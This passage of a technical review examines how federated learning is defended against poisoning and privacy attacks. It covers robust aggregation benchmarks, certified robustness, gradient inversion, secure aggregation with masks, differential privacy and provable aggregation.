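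About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, according to the abstract, or mainly MNIST, according to the body. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits so easy to learn that attacks barely affect the trained model. About half the papers spread the data evenly over participants, which is the case the proofs already cover. About 40% tested only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels. About 40% used a training method that averages after every step, which learns slowly and gives an attacker more rounds to do harm. Only 24% tested a cross-device federation, and only 4% reported how well the model worked for individual participants.

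Khan and colleagues retested three defences, mostly with 20% of participants malicious. The trimmed mean lost less than one point of accuracy on MNIST with federated averaging, but the loss reached 50% on the CIFAR10 photographs. They then used pictures of clothing to test the effect of spreading the classes more unevenly. Without an attack, moving from a moderately to a very uneven split lowered accuracy from 88% to 86%. Under attack, the same change lowered it from 80% to 59%, and a stronger attack brought it down to 51%. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that diverse data weakens the defence itself, since the model could still learn well from the uneven data without an attack.

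FLDetector, the second defence, predicts each participant's next update from its earlier ones and expels participants whose updates differ too much from the prediction. It made no mistakes on the digit and clothing datasets, but it missed every attacker on FEMNIST, which is divided by writer. When Khan and colleagues designed an attack whose updates stay close to the prediction, FLDetector missed at least some attackers in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset, training method and number of attackers. In the worst case, it expelled 62% of the honest participants.

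FedRecover is designed to repair a model after an attack, using stored copies of participants' past updates. On MNIST it raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, one percentage point short of the original. On FEMNIST and CIFAR10 it fell 11 and 19 points short. In one comparison, retraining from scratch with only the honest participants reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 76% for FedRecover with the same amount of communication. Retraining also avoids the need to store past updates, which took up about 200 GB for the small MNIST model.

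The choice of accuracy measure can also hide the harm. In one test of the trimmed mean, Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training examples from nine of the ten CIFAR10 classes. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% in the balanced version. But the average accuracy across classes was 27%, because the attack mainly reduced accuracy on the nine rare classes. A hospital consortium that reported only overall accuracy could miss a similar failure on its rarest diagnoses.

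Khan and colleagues tested only three of the 50 defences, chosen to represent different types. Their results show that the published tests often couldn't have revealed a defence's failure, but they don't show that the other 47 would fail.

### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues ran a much wider set of tests, with 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 settings. These covered MNIST and CIFAR10, similar and diverse data, and two training methods. Every participant joined every round, as in a cross-silo federation. The table gives their MNIST results for the rules described above. Both accuracy columns are averages over the model poisoning attacks, using the training method that averages after every step. The last column is the average success rate of the data poisoning attacks, most of them backdoors, over both kinds of data and both training methods.

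| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, diverse data | Data poisoning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 42.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 69.2% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 29.1% |
| Norm clipping | 82.6% | 61.8% | 75.6% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 18.8% |

Without an attack, accuracy averaged 96.9% on similar data and 93.7% on diverse data, so diversity alone lowered it by about three points. Under attack, diversity lowered the median rule's accuracy by almost 40 points, and Krum and the trimmed mean did slightly worse on diverse data than the plain average they are meant to replace. The results were more favourable on CIFAR10, where all five rules beat plain averaging overall, by 3 to 15 points.

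The best rule depends on the attack. Krum did not improve accuracy on MNIST but stopped many backdoors. Norm clipping, which caps the length of each update, preserved more accuracy than most rules, but data poisoning succeeded almost as often as with no defence. A participant that trains normally on data with a planted trigger sends an update of ordinary length, so clipping leaves it unchanged. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* had warned that an attacker might also craft the most damaging update that fits under the cap, or spread the attack over several rounds. The case Shejwalkar and colleagues made for relying on a simple cap against untargeted attacks therefore doesn't extend to backdoors.

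FLTrust was the only defence to average roughly 80% or more under model poisoning on diverse data. The next best defences, including norm clipping, averaged about 66%. But FLTrust had an advantage because the server's clean data came from the same distribution as the participants' data. In a consortium whose hospitals differ, an honest hospital's update can point away from the server's, and FLTrust then gives that hospital a trust score of zero.

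Random noise and reversed updates were among the most damaging attacks overall in the benchmark, which seems to contradict Khan and colleagues on simple attacks. On CIFAR10, noise lowered average accuracy to 50%, compared with 66% for two attacks designed to evade distance-based rules. But these figures are averages over all the defences, several of which have no protection against large disturbances. An attack can therefore greatly lower the average by defeating the weak defences, even if a good rule stops it. Someone who has already chosen a rule still needs to test it against an attack designed for that rule.

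Zhang and colleagues also rely on MNIST for half their results, and they split both datasets among participants artificially. Their figures are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting results at a hospital or bank.

### What a certificate guarantees

Since each new attack can overturn earlier test results, some researchers have looked for guarantees that hold against every attack up to a stated size, which is called certified robustness. A certificate guarantees that the model would give the same answer for one particular input even if up to $m$ participants had been malicious, whatever they sent. It doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

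A voting scheme shows where such guarantees run out. Khan and colleagues describe Ensemble FL, which forms a model from every possible group of $k$ participants and lets the models vote. If each group trains separately, a bad participant can spoil only the groups it belongs to. With $m$ bad participants out of $n$, the spoiled share of the groups is

$$q = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

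At worst, the attackers move all those votes from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by $2q$. The prediction is safe if the margin is larger than $2q$. Once $q$ reaches one half, even a unanimous vote isn't enough, so the certificate covers no predictions.

With ten participants in groups of three, there are 120 models. One bad participant can corrupt 30% of them, so any prediction with a margin above 60 points has a certificate. Two can corrupt 53%, which leaves no prediction with a certificate. Certificates are still possible against two bad participants with groups of two, but not against even one with groups of five. Smaller groups give stronger certificates, but each model learns from fewer participants and is likely to be less accurate. Unlike Krum's proof, the certificates don't require the participants' data to be similar, but diverse data makes the models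 disagree more often, which narrows the margins.

CRFL, a method from 2021, certifies predictions in another way. The server caps the model's parameters and adds random noise to them during training. To make a prediction, it adds noise to the finished model many times and takes the majority answer. The majority can't change if the attack could have moved the parameters only a short distance relative to the noise. With normally distributed noise in general, an answer that wins 99% of the noisy votes is safe against any shift smaller than 2.3 standard deviations of the noise, one that wins 60% is safe up to 0.25, and one that wins only half has no protection. The attack size at which CRFL's certificate fails depends on the cap, the noise, the length of training and the input. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the model less accurate.

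In the 2025 benchmark, data poisoning on MNIST succeeded 76.0% of the time against CRFL and 76.7% against plain averaging. The certified range therefore gave almost no practical protection against ordinary published attacks, at least with the cap and noise that Zhang and colleagues used. This doesn't disprove the certificate, which covers only attacks within its bounds.

### Has diverse data become less of a problem?

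Recent work has eased the problem mainly for federations that can give the server a trusted reference. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write in *GuardFed* that statistical rules look for updates unlike the others, and that natural differences between participants hide an attack when their data is diverse. Their defence follows FLTrust in giving the server a small clean dataset, which it enlarges with synthetic records. The server scores each update on how far it departs from a reference model and on whether it treats groups such as men and women equally. The defence includes the fairness score because an attacker can make a model unfair with little effect on its overall accuracy, for example by swapping the recorded sex of patients.

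*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of the honest outlier. The server needs no data, but it must know that a few participants are honest. It reduces all the updates to two dimensions and groups those that lie close together, using the distance between the known honest participants to decide what counts as close. A small generator model then creates artificial points around the edge of the honest group. If those points connect the group to an isolated update, the server readmits that update. In the five-participant example, the server might readmit an update of 3.0 this way.

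The developers report better results than earlier rules on MNIST, CIFAR10 and a dataset of news reading. The method relies on attackers differing from honest participants more than honest participants differ from one another. Attacks such as A Little Is Enough aim to make that false, which is easier when honest participants differ widely. Martinez del Rincon and Alouani, in *Federated Learning Security*, an undated note from Queen's University Belfast, make the same criticism of the median, trimmed mean and Krum. They are building a benchmark around attacks that resemble legitimate updates.

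It is hard to tell how much better the newer methods are, because their developers test them under different conditions. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still lists uneven data among the conditions that real federations face. It also reports that studies differ so much in their datasets, ways of dividing the data, attacks and measures that it is difficult to compare defences or judge their relevance to real use. Khan and colleagues made much the same complaint a year earlier.

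A small consortium may be unable to use aggregation rules that need a trusted reference. EnCAgg needs at least two participants that the server knows to be honest, and these can make up at most half of all honest participants. It therefore needs at least four honest participants, so three hospitals could not use it. They could use FLTrust if they agreed on a clean shared dataset, but the restrictions that keep their records apart may also prevent them from assembling one.

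## Can updates be checked while they stay secret?

The median, Krum and FLTrust all need a server that can read each participant's update, but an update can reveal the records used to compute it. With the simplest models, the server can recover a record exactly. Suppose a hospital's model predicts readmission from a patient's age and blood glucose, each multiplied by a weight, plus a constant. When the hospital takes one training step on one patient, the constant changes by some amount $c$, the age weight by $c$ times the patient's age, and the glucose weight by $c$ times the reading. If the update is 0.005 for the constant, 0.35 for age and 0.041 for glucose, the server can divide the last two numbers by the first to get the patient's age, 70, and glucose reading, 8.2.

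A training step on more than one patient's records produces an update that blends them, whether there are two patients or fifty. Without added safeguards, this blending is the update's main protection.

### Working backwards from an update

Deep networks seldom allow such a simple division, so the attacker has to search. In gradient inversion, the server looks for the input $x$ whose update would best match the one it received:

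$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\ d\big(g(x),\, g^{*}\big)$$

Here $g^{*}$ is the participant's update, $g(x)$ is the update that a guessed input would produce, and $d$ measures the difference between them. The server starts with random noise as its guess, computes the update that guess would produce, and adjusts the guess to reduce the difference. It typically repeats the last two steps about 10,000 times. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) shows nearly perfect copies of training images that an early attack of this kind recovered from four models. The post is part of a ten-part British-American series, which NIST's *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Blog Series* (2023) lists in full.

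Later tests on modern networks are less alarming. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) made the attack easier by using one image per update and letting the attacker know the labels. The server was honest but curious, meaning it followed the rules but tried to learn what it could. Of five modern networks trained on ordinary photographs, only one, Swin-T, leaked an image with recognisable structure. Two leaked faint traces of colour, and the attack on the other two produced little but noise.

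Small design choices affected whether the attack worked. Many image networks contain layers that rescale their inputs by the mean and variance of the current batch. The attack worked on a version of the ResNet18 network that rescales before each main operation, but failed on a version of the same size that rescales afterwards. When participants trained with fixed statistics instead of the batch's own, the second version became vulnerable too.

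Participants often send running averages of these statistics with their updates, and the server can undo the averaging. At the usual setting, the new average is nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the batch's value. If the server sent out a mean of 2.0 and gets back 2.3, the batch's own mean was 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5.0. Valadi and colleagues used this to strengthen their attack, which makes its failures elsewhere more convincing. (Five of the seven authors work for Scaleout Systems, a company that develops federated learning software and so has an interest in the answer.)

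Their conclusion leaves out attackers who already know what the data looks like. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) studies vision transformers, a common type of image network, when participants train only a small add-on to the model. It improves GIAS, an existing attack, by using what the update reveals about the position of each part of the image. With four images per batch, similarity to the originals rose from 0.126 to 0.628 on a scale where 1 means identical. With 16 and 32 images the gains were smaller, but the reconstructions still looked closer to the originals than those from the original GIAS. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reviews other work that has extended inversion attacks to large batches, to text, and to leaks that build up over many rounds.

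A dishonest server can recover inputs more easily because it chooses the model that participants train. It can insert a wide layer that works like the readmission model, so that simple division again recovers the inputs. Valadi and colleagues cite evidence that participants can detect such changes by inspecting the model or its gradients, but this helps only if someone at the hospital does so.

It is less certain how far this applies to clinical and financial data. Valadi and colleagues mention successful attacks on medical images but note that these relied heavily on knowledge of how such images are laid out. This should reassure hospitals only a little, because chest X-rays look much alike and public collections of them exist. Patient records and bank transactions are usually tables, and Valadi and colleagues say it remains an open question whether their results for photographs apply to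 tables.

This uncertainty has already affected a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers tried to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that gradient inversion might expose sensitive information in the models they exchanged, and the providers did not extend the project. The readmission example shows that the concern was reasonable in principle. But a hospital that takes 100 steps on batches of 50 between exchanges blends its records far more than one that takes a single step on one patient, so a regulator would need to know the training settings to judge the risk.

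In membership inference, an attacker tries only to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models usually fit the records they trained on better than new ones, so an unusually accurate prediction is evidence of membership. If all the records come from an HIV clinic, membership alone reveals a diagnosis. Uneven data makes the attack easier, according to Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues. The attack can work on the finished model, so hiding the updates does not prevent it.

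### Masks that cancel out

Secure aggregation hides each update behind random numbers that cancel out in the sum. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three participants hold the updates 4, 7 and 2. The first and second share the mask 10, the first and third share 3, and the second and third share 8.

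| Participant | Value | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | +10, +3 | 17 |
| Second | 7 | −10, +8 | 5 |
| Third | 2 | −3, −8 | −9 |
| Sum | 13 | 0 | 13 |

The server receives 17, 5 and −9, which add up to the correct total of 13. In a real system every parameter has its own masks, and each pair generates them from a short shared seed. The arithmetic also wraps round at a large fixed number, as hours do on a clock, so a masked value reveals nothing about the original.

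The scheme breaks if a participant drops out after agreeing on the masks. If the third participant loses its connection then, the server gets 17 + 5 = 22 instead of 11, because nothing cancels the masks 3 and 8. *LightSecAgg* (So, He and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual remedy, in which participants divide their seeds into shares beforehand and give these to one another. To hide the number 7, for example, a participant can draw the line 7 + 3x and hand out its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two shares determine the line and so reveal the 7, while one share alone is consistent with every possible secret. If someone drops out, the remaining participants can give the server enough shares to rebuild the missing masks.

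Recovery creates a new danger, because the third participant may only have been slow. If its masked value, −9, arrives after the server has rebuilt the masks, the server can add 11 and get the participant's private value, 2. The standard protocol prevents this by having each participant add a second, private mask. The other participants release shares of either a participant's pairwise seeds or its private mask, never both.

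A dishonest server could still tell different participants different things about who has dropped out. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) addresses this for hospitals that train on recordings of brain activity. It adds signed messages that record whose updates belong in the sum, and it makes the server commit to one list of participants' keys. These checks assume that the initial exchange of keys was honest.

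Even perfect secure aggregation protects a small federation poorly. The first participant knows the total, 13, and its own value, 4, so the other two must hold 9 between them. If the first and second share their values with each other, they learn the third's. *Lotto* (2024) notes that secure aggregation remains vulnerable when most participants are dishonest, and two participants are a majority in a group of three. In a federation of a thousand, one participant acting alone learns only the sum of the other 999 values.

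A sum also blends less data when fewer participants contribute. If three hospitals each take one step on one image, their combined update is equivalent to one from a batch of three. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* reports good reconstructions from batches of four, so secure aggregation alone would not rule out inversion here, and larger local batches would help more.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

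The masks also hide the updates of dishonest participants. If the third participant replaces its 2 with 200, it sends 189, which looks as random to the server as −9 did. The total becomes 211, and the server can't tell who caused it. The server also can't compute a median or run Krum, because it has only the sum.

Each participant can prove that its update meets a condition without revealing the update. In *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021), the condition is a size limit. Each participant first sends a commitment to every parameter, which hides the value and prevents the participant from changing it later. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof that the committed values lie within the allowed range. The server can add up the commitments without opening them.

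RoFL can limit each parameter separately or the length of the whole update, which is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. The length limit also requires a limit on each parameter, because the arithmetic wraps round and a large update could otherwise appear short. If the arithmetic wrapped at 97, for example, the square of 14 would be 2 instead of 196.

The proofs make training much slower. In tests with 48 participants, a round of training an image network with 273,000 parameters took 21 seconds with ordinary secure aggregation. Lycklama and colleagues estimated that a full proof of each update's length would raise this to about 2,250 seconds. They reduced the time to 208 seconds by training in a compressed form, which lowered accuracy from 86% to 82%. When they limited single parameters instead, spot checks brought the round down to 131 seconds, with accuracy at 85%. A text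 model with 818,000 parameters took 1.3 times as long as usual with spot checks, mainly because its training was already slow.

Spot checks work because the server chooses which parameters to test after the participants have committed to their updates. If at least 0.5% of the parameters in a bad update exceed the limit, about 3,700 random checks will miss all of them only once in 100 million times, however large the model is. If only one parameter in a model of 273,000 is too large, the same number of checks will miss it almost 99% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues consider such a narrow attack very hard to carry out. That is plausible for an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor, but less so for one who only wants to disrupt training.

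*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows a wider range of checks. Each participant splits its update and a proof of validity into shares and distributes them to the others. The other participants check the proof together under the server's supervision, then add up their shares of the valid updates. Adding the shares gives shares of the sum. For example, suppose one participant splits 7 into 10, 13 and 16, the values of 7 + 3x at x = 1, 2 and 3, and another splits 4 into 9, 14 and 19, the values of 4 + 5x at the same points. The totals, 19, 27 and 35, lie on the line 11 + 8x, so the server can recover the sum, 11, without seeing the 7 or the 4.

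EIFFeL can apply any test that checks one update at a time and uses public settings. One test that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried compares the update with one computed from public data, much as FLTrust does. EIFFeL cannot apply the median or Krum because they compare participants with one another. An earlier system, BREA, runs a version of Krum on hidden updates, but it reveals the distance between every pair of updates and, with 100 participants, took five times as long as EIFFeL.

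With 100 participants, 10 of them malicious, EIFFeL needed 2.4 seconds per round for updates of 1,000 numbers. Even the network for handwritten digits has 60,000 parameters, so the system depends on compressing updates. At 10,000 numbers, each participant spent about 11 seconds computing and handled 132 MB of data. Computing time and data both rise in proportion to the size of the update, so without compression the network with 273,000 parameters would need about five minutes and 3.6 GB per participant in every round. The error correction also requires more than three participants for every malicious one, so a federation of three could not tolerate even one malicious participant.

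### Two servers instead of one

Splitting the server's job between two organisations removes most of this overhead. In *ELSA*, by Rathee, Shen and colleagues, each participant divides its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server. If the arithmetic wraps at 100, the value 4 might become 61 and 43. Neither part reveals anything alone, but the servers can together check each update's length and discard any that are too long.

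For the network with 273,000 parameters and 48 participants, ELSA took 7.3 seconds, compared with 2,229 for RoFL. For the other two models, ELSA took 1.9 and 18.1 seconds, compared with 278 and 4,742 for RoFL. Rathee and colleagues could not get RoFL's code to run, so they used its published timings from similar machines. They also left out RoFL's compression. ELSA's advantage is too large for these differences to explain fully.

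This approach requires an extra assumption, because updates stay private only if at least one server is honest. If one server is malicious, the updates remain secret but the sum and the length checks may be wrong. Lycklama and colleagues report that companies have struggled to find a second, independent operator, while Rathee and colleagues point to working examples such as Firefox's usage statistics. A consortium of hospitals or banks may find a second operator more easily than a phone company does, because two members that don't fully trust each other could each run a server.

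*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), a paper written partly at J.P. Morgan, describes a single-server system that checks update sizes in three exchanges between server and participants. The best earlier system with similar guarantees needed 9 to 13 exchanges for a thousand participants. Armadillo leaves bad updates out of the sum without stopping the round, but it assumes that the server follows the protocol. Ma and colleagues argue that earlier claims of protection against a malicious server are unproven once size checks are added.

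| System | What it checks | Response to a bad update | Main assumption | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Size of parameters or of the update | Server can abort the round | One server | 1.3 to 29 times the usual round time, after optimisation |
| EIFFeL | Any test of one update at a time | Removes it | Over two thirds of participants honest | 2.4 seconds for 1,000 numbers and 100 participants |
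| ELSA | Size of the update | Removes it | One of two servers honest | 7.3 seconds for 273,000 parameters and 48 participants |
| Armadillo | Size of parameters or of the update | Removes it | Server follows the protocol | Three exchanges per sum |

None of these checks shows that an update came from genuine records.

### Differential privacy for the finished model

Secure aggregation protects the updates, but everyone in the federation still receives the model, which may have memorised some of its training data. Differential privacy limits what the model itself can reveal. A training procedure $A$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible models,

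$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less one record can affect the model; $\delta$ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient's record was in the training data. Leaving $\delta$ aside, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker's confidence can rise to 52.5%, and with $\varepsilon = 1$ to 73%. With $\varepsilon = 8$ it can rise to 99.97%, so the guarantee excludes almost nothing, although a real attack may achieve much less.

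The definition depends on what counts as one record. Record-level protection hides whether one entry was in the data. A patient with five entries gets weaker protection, equivalent to $5\varepsilon$ in the simplest case. Participant-level protection hides everything one participant contributed, which makes sense for phones, where a participant is usually one person. For hospitals, the model must come out much the same whether or not an entire hospital took part.

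The cost of that difference is easiest to see in the noise. To protect participants, the server or the participants first cap each update at length $M$ and then add random noise to every parameter of the sum. For a single round with $\varepsilon$ just under 1, a standard formula gives the noise a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{M \sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon} \approx 4.8\,M \quad \text{for } \delta = 0.00001 .$$

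Averaged over a thousand participants, this noise is about 0.005M in each parameter. Averaged over three hospitals, it is 1.6M, so the noise in a single parameter would typically exceed the maximum length allowed for a whole update. Protecting individual records instead would leave much less noise in the average. If the three hospitals hold 10,000 records between them and cap each record's contribution at M, the same noise adds only 0.0005M to each parameter. Every further round uses more of the privacy allowance, so real training needs more noise or a larger $\varepsilon$.

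Noise harms large models more because every parameter receives it. Across 273,000 parameters, noise of 0.005M in each adds up to a vector about 2.5M long, longer than any honest update could be, even with a thousand participants. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* reports that simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees often stay highly accurate, while neural networks can lose a lot of accuracy. Two winning teams in a British-American competition on financial crime and pandemic forecasting used differential privacy to train accurate models of the simpler kind. For larger models, NIST recommends starting with one already trained on public data and adding noise only during the final training on private data. Language models trained this way have come close to the accuracy of models trained without noise, but this method does not protect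 the public data.

Participants can each add part of the required noise. If ten hospitals use secure aggregation, each needs to add only about a third of the required standard deviation, because the server sees only the total. Without secure aggregation, each would have to add the full amount to hide its own update, and the noise in the sum would be more than three times as large. Small groups are again at a disadvantage. In a group of three, one hospital can subtract its own noise from the total, leaving 82% of the intended standard deviation, and two working together can reduce it to 58%.

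In a vertical split, such as the bank and the retailer with shared customers, the parties must match their records before adding noise, because noisy records would no longer match. NIST suggests that a trusted participant could then add the noise, or that the parties could add it jointly using cryptography.

### Caps and noise as a defence against poisoning

The cap that differential privacy needs also limits what a bad participant can do. In the glucose example, a cap of twice the honest hospitals' change would have kept the average within 10% of that change.

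A cap on the length of updates also works well against crude backdoors. In tests by Lycklama and colleagues, a single malicious participant among 30 or 40 could plant a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100. The cap stopped this, even when the attacker adapted to it. It also stopped a participant that attacked in every round, as long as the backdoor targeted common inputs, such as ordinary handwritten 7s or green cars.

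The limit was much less effective when the target was a rare input, such as a European-style 7 or an aircraft in Southwest Airlines colours. Few honest participants have such images, so their updates do little to correct the error the attacker introduced. This helps to explain why clipping stopped so few backdoors in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, and it suggests that a rare diagnosis would be easier to corrupt than a common one.

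Using noise together with the cap guarantees a limit on the effect of any attack, if the protection is at participant level. Suppose a certain failure would occur in 1% of training runs without an attacker. With $\varepsilon = 1$ for the whole of training, and again leaving $\delta$ aside, one malicious participant can raise that to at most 2.7%, and three working together to at most 20%. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is above 100% even for one attacker, so the guarantee no longer provides a useful bound.

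Hospitals are more likely to choose record-level protection, because the noise needed for participant-level protection would ruin a model trained by three hospitals. Record-level protection limits the effect of a few false records that patients supply, as long as the hospital's software caps each record's contribution correctly. It gives no comparable guarantee against a hospital that tampers with its own update.

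## Can the training run be proved correct?

Checking the size of each update limits the damage a bad one can do, but it doesn't show that participants trained as agreed. To show that, a federation has to establish four claims that need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | What can establish it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Each participant ran the agreed code | Trusted hardware at the participant, or a zero-knowledge proof of training | Whether the code is right |
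| Each participant used the agreed data | A commitment to the data before training, together with either method above | Whether the records are true |
| The server combined the updates correctly | A zero-knowledge proof of aggregation, trusted hardware at the server, or several servers that check one another | Whether the updates were any good |
| The released model is the one that training produced | A signed hash of the final model | What anyone did to the model afterwards |

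A hash is a short number computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes it. A hospital that publishes the hash of its dataset before training can't swap the records later without detection. The hash alone doesn't show that the training program read that file, so the hospital also needs trusted hardware or a proof of training. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) describes FedPoP, a system that uses cryptographic proofs to show that local training took place.

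The last claim is the easiest to establish. A hospital that receives the finished model computes its hash and compares it with the one the federation signed. Compressing the model or training it further changes the hash, so each of these steps needs its own record.

Proving that local training was done correctly takes a lot of computation because the proof has to cover every multiplication in every training step. The server's work is much simpler, and research on verifiable federated learning has mostly focused on it.

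### Proving a sum

The usual starting point is a commitment, which fixes a value without revealing it. To commit to a number $m$, a participant picks a random number $o$ and publishes

$$c = mG + oH ,$$

where $G$ and $H$ are public constants. Suppose $G$ is 5, $H$ is 11 and the arithmetic wraps at 97. Three hospitals hold the updates 4, 7 and 2 and pick the random numbers 20, 31 and 8. The first publishes 5 × 4 + 11 × 20 = 240, which wraps to 46. The other two publish 85 and 1.

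Anyone can add the three commitments, which gives 132, or 35 after wrapping. The server announces that the updates add up to 13 and the random numbers to 59. A checker computes 5 × 13 + 11 × 59 = 714, which also wraps to 35, so the total is right. If the server had announced 14, the checker would have got 40 instead of 35.

With numbers this small, a cheating server could easily find another random number that made 14 fit. Real systems use points on an elliptic curve as $G$ and $H$, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a number there. The random numbers stop outsiders from guessing an update and testing the guess.

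Proving a plain average therefore takes little more than addition, but robust aggregation rules are much harder to prove.

### Why sorting is expensive to prove

Commitments can be added directly, but comparing two hidden numbers takes more work. The server has to show that their difference is not negative without revealing the difference. A common method splits the difference into binary digits and proves that each is 0 or 1. The proof has to follow the same steps whatever the data, so it goes through every digit. Stopping at the first digit that differs, as one can when comparing visible numbers, would reveal information about the hidden ones.

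To prove a median over 100 participants, the server has to show, for every parameter, that half the values lie on each side of the median. With a million parameters, that is about 100 million comparisons. Krum requires computing the distance between each of 4,950 pairs of million-parameter updates and then ranking the results. Ordinary decimal arithmetic also takes too much computation to prove, so these systems multiply every value by a large constant and round the result to a whole number.

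### A filter that can be proved

Lesaignoux and colleagues designed their aggregation rule with these overheads in mind. It compares each update with a single reference, so each participant's update requires only one decision, whether to include it. A round works as follows.

1. Each participant scales its update to length 1. It publishes signed commitments to every parameter and to the original length, and gives the server the values behind them.
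2. The server adds up the scaled updates to get a reference direction. It computes how closely each update agrees with that direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite, and proves the calculation.
3. The server accepts every update that scores above a public threshold. For each participant it commits to a 1 (accepted) or a 0 (rejected) and proves that the digit is correct.
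4. The server multiplies each update by its digit, restores the original lengths, and averages. It proves this too, without revealing how many updates it accepted.

Suppose the scaled updates are (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.6, 0.8), and the threshold is 0.903, the value used in the speed tests. The reference is their sum, (2.56, 1.08), and the scores are 0.92, 0.99 and 0.86, so the server rejects the last update. To avoid proving a square root, the server compares squares. The last update's dot product with the reference is 2.4, and its square, 5.76, is below the required 6.29.

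If that update came from a children's hospital with accurate records, the proof would still be valid, because the server applied the rule correctly. The hospital would never find out, because only the server knows who was rejected. Lesaignoux and colleagues designed it this way so that attackers can't adjust their updates until they pass. An honest hospital with unusual patients might therefore send updates for months without learning that none were used.

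With this design, a hired server operator can no longer leave out a bank's update unnoticed, as it could in the basic scheme. Participants post their commitments to a public board that nobody can edit afterwards, and the checker takes the list of inputs from there. If the server omits or replaces an update, the proof fails. Signatures include the round number, so nobody can reuse an old submission.

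The threat model allows up to half the participants to be malicious and to coordinate, and it allows the server to cheat in any way. The public proof reveals nothing about individual updates, but the server sees every update in the clear and could attempt gradient inversion. Lesaignoux and colleagues leave the privacy of updates aside, saying that all three problems together are too much for one article.

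They tested the filter on handwritten characters, tweets and an artificial table of records, with 10% to 40% of participants malicious. The main text gives 30 participants for the handwriting and the appendix gives 50; the other two datasets had 20. Across six attacks, accuracy with the filter averaged 2.7 percentage points below that of an unattacked federation. The gap was 2.8 points when using the median and 4.1 with Krum, even though Krum was given the true number of attackers. An earlier method from the same group had a gap of 1.8 points but is impractical to prove.

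The difference from the median is too small to matter, but the result is useful because a provable rule did about as well as rules that are hard to prove. The average hides a weak spot. On the artificial table, one attack by 40% of participants lowered accuracy from 92% to about 80%. None of the attacks planted a backdoor, although the threat model includes backdoors.

The running times are less certain than the accuracy. For 100 participants and a million parameters, Lesaignoux and colleagues estimate that a round's proof takes 147 seconds to produce and 86 seconds to check. For 1,000 participants, the estimates are 30 and 14 minutes. These figures come from a calculator that adds up the time for cryptographic operations, not from actual runs. One estimate looks odd because, with 100 participants, a model ten times larger raises the proving time only from 108 to 147 seconds, while in the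 group's own measurements the main proofs grew in proportion to model size.

If the server might collude with a participant to let a malformed update through, each participant must also prove that it scaled its update properly, which takes an estimated 156 seconds for a million parameters.

If the main estimates are accurate, 500 rounds with 100 participants would need about 32 hours of proving and checking. The group argues that this is acceptable for medical imaging, where collecting and preparing scans takes far longer. That seems right for a few hospitals, but phones would struggle to produce a commitment for every parameter in every round.

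### Hiding the updates from the servers too

In *PRoVEFL*, Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) aim to combine robustness, a verified result and secret updates. Their system uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and obtain an encrypted answer. Two or more servers each hold part of the decryption key, and decryption requires every part. The threat model allows any participant and all but one of the servers to be malicious.

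Sorting encrypted numbers is slow, so the servers sort them outside the encryption. They jointly create a random multiplier that none of them knows and multiply every value by it before decrypting anything. If the multiplier is 7 and two participants hold 4 and 9, the servers decrypt 7 × (4 − 9) = −35. The minus sign shows which value is smaller without directly revealing either value. This is enough to run Krum or the trimmed mean, and a similar method works for FLTrust.

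Participants also publish commitments to their updates, and the servers check one another's results against them. If a check fails, the honest server withholds its part of the key and the round stops. A malicious server can therefore block training but should not be able to falsify these results.

Kasyap and colleagues tested up to 200 participants and models of up to 818,000 parameters. Their most impressive timing is 1.06 seconds for the largest model, about 17 times faster than ELSA. That timing is for a simple size check, however, and the ELSA time is identical to the one Rathee and colleagues published earlier, so the two systems were probably timed on different machines.

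The more elaborate rules take much longer. With two servers and 100,000 parameters, the encrypted part of the trimmed mean took 14 seconds for 50 participants and 161 seconds for 100. Krum took more than 100 seconds for 100 participants and needed 13 GB of communication. Each participant's own computation took only about 0.2 seconds.

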